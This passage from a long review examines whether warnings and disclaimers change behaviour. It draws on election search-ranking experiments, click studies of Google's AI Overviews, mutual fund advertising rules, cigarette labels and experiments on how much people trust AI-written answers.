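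An experiment by Ludolph and colleagues, described by Epstein and colleagues, tested a warning closer to a generic disclaimer. Participants saw search results on vaccination, half for and half against, with warnings in Google's information box on the results page. A general warning that the search might turn up misleading information had little or no effect on people's knowledge and attitudes unless clear factual information came with it. The topics and measures differ too much for an exact comparison with the election banner, but the contrast suggests that the banner worked because it gave people information about the particular page.

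### Objections to the voting experiments

Zweig accepts that ranking influences votes but argues that Epstein and Robertson greatly exaggerated the effect. Their measure adds the gains from two opposite manipulations, but a real search engine would favour one candidate, so the sum overstates what either manipulation could achieve. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100%.

Zweig also objects to the choice of candidates. The American participants were judging Australian politicians they knew almost nothing about, so nearly any information might have moved them. The Indian experiment was more realistic because its 2,150 participants were choosing among well-known candidates during the 2014 national election. There the vote manipulation power was 10.6%, and by Zweig's calculation the rankings shifted only 2% to 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate. The Indian results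 match the headline figure of 20% only if people who moved away from the favoured candidate are left out. The often-quoted 80% comes from one of many demographic subgroups, and anyone who checks enough small groups will find an extreme result by chance.

The argument also matters for policy, because *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023) presented the 2015 paper to a US Senate subcommittee on competition. The 2015 paper estimates the largest winning margin that a search engine could control in a two-candidate race by multiplying the share of voters with internet access, the share of those voters who are undecided, and the vote manipulation power. If the vote manipulation power combines two manipulations, the estimate is too high.

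The researchers have conceded some of this. In the 2017 paper, they call their results an "upper-bound" on the influence of rankings on undecided voters. They had chosen the most slanted pages they could find, participants could not change the search query, and the sample did not represent British voters. Later papers address other doubts. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* cites more than a dozen full or partial replications and extends the work to topics outside politics. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce larger shifts, so a single-exposure experiment may also understate the effect. These papers strengthen the case that the effect exists, though much of the evidence comes from Epstein's own institute, and they do not resolve Zweig's arithmetical objection to the election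 estimate.

That arithmetic barely affects the finding about warnings, because the researchers used the same measure in every condition. Subtracting the people who switched away from the favoured candidate from those who switched toward that candidate gives a net shift of 19.1% of participants with no alert, 11.0% with the banner and 6.5% with the detailed alert. The alerts reduce the shift by about the same proportion on this measure as on the original one.

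The artificial setting is a bigger problem. Participants saw the banner in one session on an unfamiliar site, so they had no time to get used to it, and the researchers could not say how long its effect would last. Google's users may see the same disclaimer several times a day. The experiment also measured persuasion, not accuracy, since there is no correct vote. A banner that makes a biased list less persuasive does not necessarily help anyone tell true claims from false ones.

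### One answer above the links

An answer box shows a single answer instead of a list of competing results. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested boxes modelled on the featured snippets that Google introduced in 2014. In the first experiment, 421 American voters researched two Australian candidates using biased search results. Half also saw a box above the results that favoured the same candidate. Vote manipulation power was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who saw the box opened 21% fewer results.

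A second experiment with 177 voters placed a biased box above balanced results. The balanced results alone produced no significant change in votes. With the box, vote manipulation power was 38.6%, about the same as for an entire biased ranking in the 2017 study. The wording was blunt. One box began, "Julia Gillard is the better candidate." Ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness did not shift significantly toward the favoured one, which the researchers attribute partly to how little information the box contained. Participants seem to have followed a recommendation without learning much, though some may have guessed what the experimenters wanted.

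People who noticed the bias in this experiment shifted much less than those who did not (12.5% compared with 44.4%), the reverse of the pattern in the first experiment. Only 23 people noticed, so the figure is rough. But if noticing the bias protected them, a warning that reliably pointed out the fault in a single answer might protect others.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of position, because both compared a box at the top of the page with no box. The box also added a new statement to the page, and the researchers did not test the same box lower down. Their third experiment suggests that position is only part of the explanation. Participants put questions to a simulated voice assistant, which gave both groups the same answers with the candidates' names exchanged. A single spoken answer produced a vote manipulation power of 43.8%, with no page or ranking. Some of the influence of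 a top-of-page answer may therefore come from its being the only direct answer, and moving it down the page would not remove that influence.

Featured snippets also change what people click on outside the laboratory. Epstein and colleagues cite an analysis of 112 million searches in which the first ordinary result received 26.0% of clicks when there was no snippet and 19.6% when there was one.

### What people click when an AI summary appears

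Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) gives comparable figures for AI Overviews. Pew, an American polling organisation, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without.

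Google rejected the findings, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Both criticisms have some merit. Pew had not captured the pages that people saw in March, so it ran the searches again in April and assumed that any summary that appeared then had also appeared in March. The searches that produced summaries also differed from those that didn't. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop usually wants to click through to it, whereas someone who asks a question may be content with an answer on the page. Searches with summaries would then lead to fewer clicks even if the summaries had no influence.

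*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) adjusted statistically for the type of search and each user's habits, but its data are also observational and it makes no causal claim. Agarwal and Sen's randomized field experiment is the better answer to Google. It followed about 1,000 users for two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). Besides the 38% drop in clicks on ordinary results, it found a 33% rise in searches that ended without a click, as Xu and colleagues report. Pew's figures imply a 47% drop in clicks. The samples differ, but the experiment suggests that the summaries caused most of the gap Pew observed.

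Fewer clicks do not prove that readers believe the answers more, because a reader who gets a correct answer has no need to open a page, and one who distrusts the answer may run another search. The figures are better evidence of how often people check answers, as Google asks them to do in its longer disclaimers. Pew's 1% is somewhat low because Pew recorded at most three of the links in each summary, but clicks on summary links and ordinary results together still came to about 9% of visits. Unless people click more often when an answer is wrong, roughly nine in ten wrong answers go to readers who open none of the pages Pew counted.

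### Moving the AI answer

As of December 2026, no published study appears to isolate the effect of position for Google's AI Overviews. Pew's study and Agarwal and Sen's both compared pages with and without a summary. The results for featured snippets may not apply to AI Overviews, since Li and Aral found that people trusted the same text more in a snippet layout than under an AI label.

The nearest test is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment that placed an AI summary at the top or in the middle of a results page. Some summaries stressed a topic's benefits and others its harms. Among participants with more trust in AI, the summaries shifted several of the measured attitudes and intentions compared with pages that had no summary. There was a weak sign that the top position mattered more to these participants when the summary stressed benefits. That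 result fell just short of statistical significance for attitudes (p = 0.078) and was weaker for intentions. There was no such sign for summaries that stressed harms. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that the presence of an AI summary influences trusting readers than that its position does.

This leaves open how much Google could achieve by showing the Overview lower down. A field experiment like Agarwal and Sen's could test this by adding a group of users who saw the same Overview below the first few links. If those users opened more pages and accepted fewer wrong answers, Google would have a remedy that does not depend on anyone reading a warning.

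## Mutual fund advertising: a required warning put to the test

The election banner was new to everyone who saw it, so that experiment could not show how people treat a warning they have seen many times. American mutual fund advertisements have carried such a warning for years, and several teams have tested it. A mutual fund pools money from many investors to buy shares or bonds. Most companies run several funds and advertise the ones that have performed best. Taha (2015), in *Selling the Outlier*, cites a survey of magazine advertisements in which the median advertised stock fund ranked at the 79th percentile of its company's stock funds over the past year and at the 88th over the past five. High returns come mostly from luck and seldom last, while low fees persist and raise an investor's returns in the long run.

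### What the law requires, and why

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sets requirements for mutual fund advertisements in its Rule 482. A stock fund that advertises its returns must give the yearly average over one, five and ten years, which limits its ability to pick a flattering period. It must also warn that "past performance does not guarantee future results", that investors may lose money, and that current returns may be higher or lower than those quoted. Funds may reword the warning if they keep its meaning clear.

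The SEC once banned these advertisements. In 1977 it proposed allowing them, and in 1988 it explained that the three standard periods would show what short-term and long-term investors had earned and give some idea of how much returns vary. On this reasoning, past returns are useful information if companies present them fairly. Palmiter and Taha (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, think the figures mislead investors however companies present them. They want at least a stronger warning, and ask the SEC to consider restoring the ban. Elsewhere they trace the policy to a belief that investors "can fend for themselves" once they have adequate disclosure.

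The case against a ban has some support. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, called the evidence mixed. Some studies suggested that investors swayed by performance advertising could still beat the market or other funds, and industry surveys found that investors relied more on advisers and other sources.

The SEC did not treat its warning as a release from responsibility. Under a note in the SEC's companion rule, *Sales literature deemed to be misleading*, a company that includes the required information must still obey the laws against fraud.

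### Two warnings compared

In *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested the required wording on more than 500 students from two universities. Each student read one version of an advertisement for a fictional stock fund that had outperformed its peers. The researchers modelled the advertisement on a real one from *Money* magazine and varied the strength and prominence of the warning. The students then estimated the fund's future returns and rated how likely they were to invest.

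Students who saw the required warning expected returns just as high as students who saw no warning did, and were just as willing to invest.

The stronger warning first advised readers not to expect the quoted performance to continue. It then cited studies showing that funds that beat their peers generally do not keep doing so, and ended, "Strong past performance is often a matter of chance." According to Taha, one of the experimenters, it reduced the returns students expected and their willingness to invest by 12% to 23%, depending on the measure. On some measures, the students disregarded the high past returns completely.

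The researchers told the students to read the advertisement and answer questions about it. According to a 2010 Dow Jones report, they conceded that this probably made warnings look more effective than they are. The good result for the stronger wording is therefore less convincing, since people leafing through a magazine may never read it. Even students told to read the advertisement ignored the required wording, which makes that result look worse.

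### Why "does not guarantee" changes nothing

Investors already know that nobody can guarantee a return. Taha (2019, *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs*) argues that the required warning may even suggest that high past returns are a good predictor, though not a certain one.

Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, found that people do read it this way. They asked 167 people to choose between two fictional funds with the same average return. One fund's returns rose every quarter and the other's followed no pattern. Among people whose advertisements carried the required warning, 81% recognized it afterwards. But people favored the rising fund more strongly the longer its returns had risen, and the warning made no difference.

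On a nine-point scale, participants agreed that past performance does not guarantee future results (7.5 on average), but they also leaned toward agreeing that past performance is highly relevant to future results (5.7). Asked what the warning meant, they preferred "a helpful but uncertain indicator" (7.0) to "completely irrelevant" (4.3). People noticed the warning and believed it, but interpreted it in a way that left their decision unchanged.

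The warning "AI responses may include mistakes" has the same weakness. It is true whether a system errs in one answer out of a thousand or one out of two, so a reader who thinks AI answers are nearly always right can agree with it and keep relying on them. A concrete statement such as "winning funds generally do not keep winning" contradicts the belief behind the decision to buy, so a reader who accepts it has to reconsider that decision.

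In a second experiment with 120 people, Johnson and colleagues used a blunt warning that "mutual funds cannot perform any better than luck" and that past performance is therefore irrelevant. Average likelihood of buying fell from 6.6 to 5.7 on a nine-point scale. Moving the warning from the bottom of the advertisement to the top had no significant effect on buying, and people were less likely to remember the required wording when it was at the top. Putting Google's disclaimer first on the page, as some critics want, may therefore do little more than get it noticed if the wording stays the same.

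The blunt wording changed opinions more reliably than it changed what people would do with money. In a third experiment, it removed participants' preference for the fund with the longer winning run but did not significantly change how they divided an imaginary $1,000. University staff, most of whom had invested before, rated themselves less likely to buy the advertised fund, but not significantly less likely to ask an adviser to move money into it.

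### Specific wording sometimes fails too

Johnson and colleagues also tried a sentence citing scientific research that index funds, which track the market, outperform managed funds over the long term. It worked no better than the SEC's warning. The researchers think it failed because it did not mention that past performance is irrelevant. Participants also saw an advertisement for only one fund, so they had no index fund to choose instead.

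Practical advice helped when people could follow it immediately. In three experiments reported in *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021), 1,600 people chose 60 times between a cheap fund and an expensive one, with real earnings that depended on the returns. The standard warning did not help most participants, and those with low financial literacy chose worse with it than with no advice. Leeds University Business School's *'Past performance' disclaimer does not lead to good investment decisions* suggests that people without stock market experience took high fees as a sign of quality. A disclaimer that pointed out the advantage of low fees reliably improved choices.

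The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, found a similar problem with disclaimers on testimonials. Until 2009, an advertiser could feature a customer who had lost an unusual amount of weight if a clear disclaimer warned that the result was not typical. Even with prominent, strongly worded disclaimers, between 44.1% and 70.5% of participants in one FTC study believed that a dietary supplement would benefit at least half of the people who tried it. The FTC then withdrew the protection, and advertisers who cannot show that a customer's result is typical now have to state what customers generally achieve.

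Stating the typical result worked better, but only partly. In one advertisement, customers claimed to have lost 24 to 36 pounds. Of the participants who saw it without a disclosure, 67% thought new users would lose at least 20 pounds on average. When the advertisement added that the average user loses about 10 pounds, 46% still thought so.

A cigarette disclaimer did even worse. For years, tobacco companies could advertise cigarettes as additive-free if they added that this "does NOT mean a safer cigarette". The disclaimer is short and directly addresses the mistaken belief that additive-free cigarettes are safer. Yet in an experiment that Taha describes, it undid only a little of the false reassurance from the claim. In 2017 the maker of Natural American Spirit agreed with the Food and Drug Administration to remove "additive free" from its packs and advertisements.

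Green and Armstrong (2012) reviewed 18 experiments relevant to government-mandated disclaimers. They concluded that the messages increased confusion in all 18 and were useless or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. The mutual fund experiments support this conclusion for the required warning, but not for every possible warning.

### Unread terms and disclosed conflicts

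Most people don't read contract terms at all. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. Opening it took almost no effort, so the researchers attributed the neglect to the effort of reading and understanding it. One company hid a $1,000 reward offer in its license terms, and it took four months for anyone to claim it, according to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*.

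A license agreement is much longer than Google's one-sentence disclaimer, so these figures do not predict how many people read the disclaimer. They are a better guide to how many will follow a link to a help page for the rest of the advice. The same article proposes a standard warning box that sellers would have to reserve for unfavorable terms customers do not expect, so that the box remained worth reading.

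Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. They suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for an accurate guess, about $20 when they earned more for a high guess and kept this secret, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The guessers allowed for the disclosed conflict, but not by enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was secret, so disclosure made them less accurate.

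The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and felt freer to mislead because they had given a warning. We can only guess whether a disclaimer makes a search company less careful in the same way. Google's answers became more accurate between Oumi's two tests, while a disclaimer was in use throughout. A company also has reasons to improve its product that an adviser in a one-off experiment lacks.

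There is better evidence that disclaimers soften blame. Asay and Hales studied the cautionary statements that companies attach to their forecasts. People who saw one rated the company's press release as less reliable (4.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.36), but CFO magazine reported that both groups lowered their valuations by roughly the same amount. In a second experiment, investors who had seen the disclaimer felt less wronged. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reported the professors' conclusion that such disclaimers protect companies more than investors. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) likewise found that clauses people had never read harmed them once they discovered that a seller had deceived them. A warning can therefore make people less inclined to complain about a decision that hurt them, even if it didn't inform that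 decision.

### Warnings that changed behavior

Graphic cigarette labels are the strongest counterexample. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), Brewer, Hall and colleagues put labels on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Some smokers got pictures on the front and back of the pack showing the harm smoking does, while the others got the usual text warning on the side. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

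The gains are modest, but smoking is a hard habit to change and the comparison group also had a warning. The pictures showed a particular injury, covered much of the pack, and appeared each time the smoker reached for a cigarette. They also led smokers to think and talk more about the harm. A health answer above the search results could name the harm that might follow from relying on it, even if few people would want to see pictures of that harm.

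Smokers saw these labels many times a day for a month, so frequent exposure does not make a warning useless, at least over that period. The same warning is also right for every cigarette, because all cigarettes are harmful, an advantage that no disclaimer on search answers can have.

### How far the comparison reaches

The blunt fund warning shares this advantage. Investors should give little weight to almost any advertised past return, so a fixed warning to ignore the number is right nearly every time. Taha raised an awkward question about this with Dow Jones. If a good disclosure makes people disregard the data, why permit the data at all? A company would not pay to advertise a figure that everyone ignored because of the warning beside it.

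That argument for a ban does not apply to AI Overviews, because most of them are right. The remedy of stronger wording would also need adapting, since "Do not rely on this answer" would be bad advice about nine times in ten, according to Oumi's February figures. Google could make its disclaimer more concrete by publishing an error rate, as the FTC makes advertisers state a typical result, but readers would still not know which answers to check.

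The comparison is also limited because people choose funds far less often than they search. When they choose a fund, they have a good deal of money at stake and time to think. If the required warning fails under those conditions, a similar sentence is unlikely to do better with someone who wants an answer in seconds. People who search every day have more chances to learn from experience. But participants in the 60-choice experiments kept chasing past returns even though they saw the result of every choice, perhaps partly because luck hid the cheaper fund's advantage. Search users often don't find out whether an answer was right, and a reader misled about a liver test may not discover the mistake for years.

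## Experiments on trust in AI answers: labels, links and error warnings

Experiments with fund advertisements and election results give only indirect evidence about AI answers. Since 2024, several teams have tested labels, links and warnings on AI-written text, and the largest of these experiments used answers that Google had generated.

### The same text under two labels

In January 2024 Li and Aral put nine questions to Google's Search Generative Experience, the trial version of AI Overviews, and saved the answers. Five questions concerned policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and four were simpler requests for information, such as how often adults need vaccines. That spring, 4,927 Americans read the answers and rated each for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants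 also rated, on the same scale, how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

Li and Aral randomly divided the participants into six groups of about 800. They showed one group the plain text and told them that AI had written it. They showed another group the same words laid out as a featured snippet and said, falsely, that AI had not written them. The other four groups knew that the text came from AI, and each saw one addition to it. The table shows how far each group's average ratings differed from those for the plain AI text.

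| What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet layout, "not AI" label | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI text with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI text with colored highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI text with other users' verdicts | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI text with Google's explanation | −0.01 | +0.01 |

All of these differences are small. Trust ratings were 0.04 points lower with the AI label, on a scale with a range of six, which is less than one percent. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. In a stricter check, Li and Aral reshuffled the groups at random 500 times and found a gap at least this large in about 27% of the shuffles, so the label may or may not have reduced trust. It did make people slightly more reluctant to share the text, an effect that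 remained significant under the same check.

The label significantly lowered trust in only one of the nine answers, which was about government policies to fight inflation. That answer wrongly recommended higher public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. One significant result in nine can easily occur by chance, so this doesn't show that the label made readers more alert to errors. The answer about vaccines also contained an error, and the label did not significantly lower trust in it.

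### Links that work whether or not they are valid

Li and Aral found that bad links raise trust as much as good ones through a test within the group that saw links. For seven of the nine answers, they prepared a second version with one bad link, and each participant saw three of these versions at random. The bad link was broken in five of the seven and opened an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust in the answers with a bad link was 0.02 points lower, which is not a significant difference.

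Participants paid some attention to the links. They spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people who saw the plain text, and they looked longest at the first answer. But a bad link in that first answer did not lower their trust in it. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

Google defended its disputed health answers partly by saying that they linked to reputable sources. In this experiment, links made people more confident in an answer whether or not the links supported it, so links alone are a poor safeguard. Opening them does seem to help. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which people were more accurate, and relied on AI answers more appropriately, when they clicked on the links. A disclaimer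 that asks readers to double-check depends on them using the links, but the presence of links may already have persuaded them that they don't need to check.

### Colored highlighting and Google's explanation

For the highlighting group, Li and Aral marked statements green if they had found a valid reference and orange if they had found conflicting evidence online. Some answers had both colors and others had only orange. In the instructions, they told participants that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere and orange meant it had found different content or none.

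Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence it shows is high or low. Their design cannot fully support this, because no participant saw an answer with only green highlighting. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colors, while the average loss across the two versions was 0.16 points. If each version received about half the ratings, the orange-only answers lost about a third of a point and the two-color answers lost almost nothing. This suggests that people responded to what the colors meant, not just to the presence of color.

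The highlighting did not obviously make participants more careful. Those who saw it spent about five seconds less on each answer than those who saw plain text, so some of them may have dismissed the doubtful answers without examining them. The researchers chose the colors by hand and did not test whether participants could tell right statements from wrong ones. Highlighting based on an answer's measured accuracy could work differently.

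Google's explanation is the closest thing in this experiment to a generic disclaimer. Li and Aral adapted it from the company's introduction to the feature. Its "pros" included the claim that support from high-quality web results allowed the system to "significantly mitigate" problems such as hallucination (inventing facts). Its "cons" were that the system could misinterpret pages, misstate facts and show bias. On average, the text had effectively no effect on trust (−0.01 points), but it significantly raised both trust and willingness to share among people who had never used generative AI. A notice that lists a system's faults alongside its safeguards can therefore reassure people who have no experience with the technology.

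The experiment has important limits as a guide to AI Overviews. Participants reported how much they trusted the answers but did not have to act on them. Each answer appeared alone on a page, so Li and Aral could not measure how much the top position adds to trust. They also varied the cues independently of whether the text was right, so a rise or fall in trust was not in itself good or bad.

### A static disclaimer and real decisions

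For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 Americans online and compared their answers to questions before and after they read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants could earn a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers deliberately made good and bad advice about equally common.

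One group read the advice unchanged. A second group read it with the same disclaimer at the end each time, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and explained that the chatbot might not know the user's full circumstances. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had given a low probability. A fourth group read the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

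Bo and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, since only those cases force a choice. They compared how often people switched to the advice when it was right and when it was wrong:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed.

At a ratio of 1, people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. The ratio rises when people become more selective about which advice they follow, but not when they only become more cautious about all advice.

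| LSAT questions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

People who read the unchanged advice could barely tell good advice from bad. With the disclaimer, they followed less wrong advice and slightly more right advice, and the ratio improved statistically significantly (p = 0.04). The highlighting and the missing answer reduced overreliance even more, but those groups also followed less of the right advice, and their ratios did not improve significantly. The disclaimer group was also the only one whose confidence rose significantly less after following bad advice than after good advice.

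This result favors generic disclaimers, which is surprising because a sentence that never changes doesn't indicate which advice is wrong. Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to stop people from following the advice out of habit. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so anyone who stops to reread the argument has a fair chance of spotting a flaw in the advice.

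The jars fit this explanation, since nobody can check a count of 856 jellybeans by thinking harder. On that task, the disclaimer made people more cautious but not more selective. They moved less far toward the advice, but the ratio did not improve significantly, whether "following" meant moving toward the advice at all, moving more than halfway or adopting it almost completely. A patient who asks Google for the normal range of a liver test is in a similar position, because rereading the answer will not reveal an error in it.

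There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the LSAT result. The researchers compared the ratio with the control group's twelve times across the two tasks, so one result at p = 0.04 could be luck. Final scores on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which Bo and colleagues point out is itself a way of making people think. Someone who turns to a search engine often has no answer of their own to compare. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore it.

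A warning's value also depends on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose 100 answers contradict what readers first thought, and 9 of them are wrong, as in Oumi's February test of AI Overviews. At the rates in the table, readers of unchanged advice would accept about 60 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Highlighting would lead them to reject about 13 more of the right answers and fewer than two more of the wrong ones. With the disclaimer, they would accept about 65 right answers and 4 wrong ones. These figures are only illustrative, because real readers would probably follow advice more often if they had learned that it was usually right. Still, a fall in overreliance doesn't by itself make a warning successful, since readers may also reject more right answers.

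### A tutor that gave bad advice

A classroom experiment supports the same conclusion. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave students on an advanced database course at a Canadian university a chatbot tutor built on GPT-4. The assignment earned bonus marks toward the course grade, and 199 students completed it. They answered the opening question alone and could then revise their answers with the tutor's help. For about half the students, the tutor ended every reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. The model worded this reminder slightly differently each time.

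The tutor was bad at this question, which the researchers had not intended. Students who consulted it lost an average of 0.10 marks on the one-mark question, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 marks on average, compared with 0.14 for the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The students who saw the disclaimers also wrote longer messages to the tutor, about 26 words compared with 22, perhaps because they explained their own thinking or questioned its replies.

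The disclaimers made no significant difference to how much the students said they trusted the tutor, but the students' marks suggest the disclaimers may have helped. Asking only about trust would have missed this possible benefit. However, the tutor misled nearly everyone, and these conditions favor any disclaimer because being more cautious about all advice helps when most of it is bad.

The students did not think checking the tutor's answers should be their job. They asked for citations, links to the course material and a confidence percentage for each answer. One wanted a guarantee that "any mistakes are on" the tutor "and not on me". A disclaimer leaves the checking to the user, but this student was using the tutor partly to avoid that work.

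### Warnings and ratings of trust

Most tests of error warnings have measured only what people think of the text or its source, and most have found little effect. In 2024 Metzger and colleagues compared disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations with changes in how assertively it wrote. According to a summary by Degachi and colleagues, the disclaimers did not change trust, but adjusting the assertiveness could. In a related study of 57 people searching for health information, Degachi and colleagues varied how warm and formal the system sounded. They think tone could influence how often people use the source pages, though the study is too small to settle much.

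The finding about assertiveness is relevant to AI Overviews, which usually read as settled fact but have a plain statement underneath that answers may be wrong. If tone affects trust and disclaimers do not, readers will tend to believe the answers. Google could make the prose more tentative, but if it hedged every answer, the hedging would become another generic disclaimer.

In *AI Talking Science*, German adults read a chatbot's advice on whether sunscreen with nanoparticles is safe. Half of them also saw a notice that the chatbot's sources were unknown and its quality might be poor. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at an average of 4.77 with the notice and 4.91 without it, and the advice's credibility at 4.62 with the notice and 4.79 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Just over half the participants failed a question about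 what they had learned about the chatbot's sources, but the notice still had no significant effect when those participants were excluded.

The advice in that experiment was correct, so a notice that made people doubt it would have left them worse informed, yet it would have counted as effective by the researchers' measure. Many experiments on trust share this problem, because participants read only good text or the researchers do not separate ratings of good and bad text. When such an experiment finds that a warning did not measurably reduce trust, the result does not show whether the warning helped people choose which text to trust.

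*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific text attributed to AI. Across them, the type of disclaimer did not consistently affect how people judged the text. In the third experiment, a basic disclaimer had the same effect as no disclaimer. That comparison is the closest to Google's practice, and it suggests that a short, general disclaimer barely changes readers' opinion of the text.

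### Can a disclaimer raise trust?

More surprisingly, participants in the third experiment found the text more credible after reading a longer disclaimer, whether it described AI's limitations or its strengths. Both versions worked equally well, so the effect probably didn't come from admitting faults. Perhaps any fuller account of how the system works makes it seem more familiar or more professional. Google's explanation in Li and Aral's experiment may have reassured people new to AI in the same way.

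*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, August 2026) offers a different explanation, that users take a warning as a sign of honesty. In this exploratory study, 52 people, most with a master's degree, gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages on finance, health and AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Respondents rated how much they trusted the passage, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

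Placement had no statistically significant effect on the reported influence of the disclaimer. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.23 for small type at the end, 3.40 for bold type and 3.26 for the banner. But even passages with no disclaimer averaged 3.12, so a score slightly above 3 is not evidence of influence. Respondents may have picked the middle of the scale because the question made no sense to them, or may have answered about disclaimers in general. Either way, the measure is too crude to show that placement does not matter.

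The same problem undermines the paper's evidence for "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a standard notice. For passages about AI, Todkar contrasts a score of 3.11 for the top banner with 3.12 for no disclaimer, but a difference of 0.01 between small groups is meaningless. Todkar also concludes that disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust, but reports average trust only by subject and by the presence of persuasive phrases, not by the presence of a disclaimer. The high overall average, 3.94 out of 5, cannot show whether the disclaimers affected trust.

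The idea about honesty rests on answers to open-ended questions at the end of the survey. One respondent wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. The hypothesis is reasonable, since people often think better of an adviser who admits uncertainty. To test it, a researcher would have to assign the disclaimer at random, ask participants how honest the system seems, and check whether those who find it more honest also follow more of its wrong answers.

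Labels that disclose the use of AI give some further support to the general idea, although they identify who wrote a text rather than warn that it may be wrong. *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated* (2025) reports an experiment with 304 people who saw an advertisement with or without such a label. The label reduced trust by making people think more about AI and about attempts to persuade them, but it also increased trust through another path. Such opposing effects can cancel out, so a label can influence trust even when its average effect is near zero.

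In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science texts with and without a label disclosing that AI had produced them. According to The Debrief, the label made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. If this holds up, such a label makes readers worse at telling true from false. But this was a single experiment on social media content, and the labels did not warn of errors, so the result may not apply to Google's disclaimer. It does show why researchers need to test true and false text separately, since an average over both would have hidden the harm.

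For now, it is plausible that disclaimers raise trust when they are longer or when readers have little experience of AI. There is no good evidence that a single sentence such as "AI responses may include mistakes" does so.

### How much do readers already discount AI text?

The weak results may mean that readers miss generic warnings, forget them or see no reason to apply them to the answer at hand. Or readers may already know that AI makes mistakes and trust its answers less, in which case they learn nothing new from a warning. The difference matters for responsibility because a company has a better case that users chose to take the risk if they already allow for errors.

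Some findings suggest that people are wary of chatbots. In a second experiment, the sunscreen researchers presented the same advice as coming from either a chatbot or a human scientist. People rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. The database students were skeptical from the start. Asked whether they trusted chatbots to be accurate and reliable, they averaged 3.15 on a seven-point scale, toward the disagree end.

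But readers discount AI text much less when the alternative is a search result. In Li and Aral's experiment, the gap was 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant under their stricter test. Labels also do not reliably make AI text less persuasive. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policy with varying authorship labels. Labeling the messages as AI-written did not stop people from believing them.

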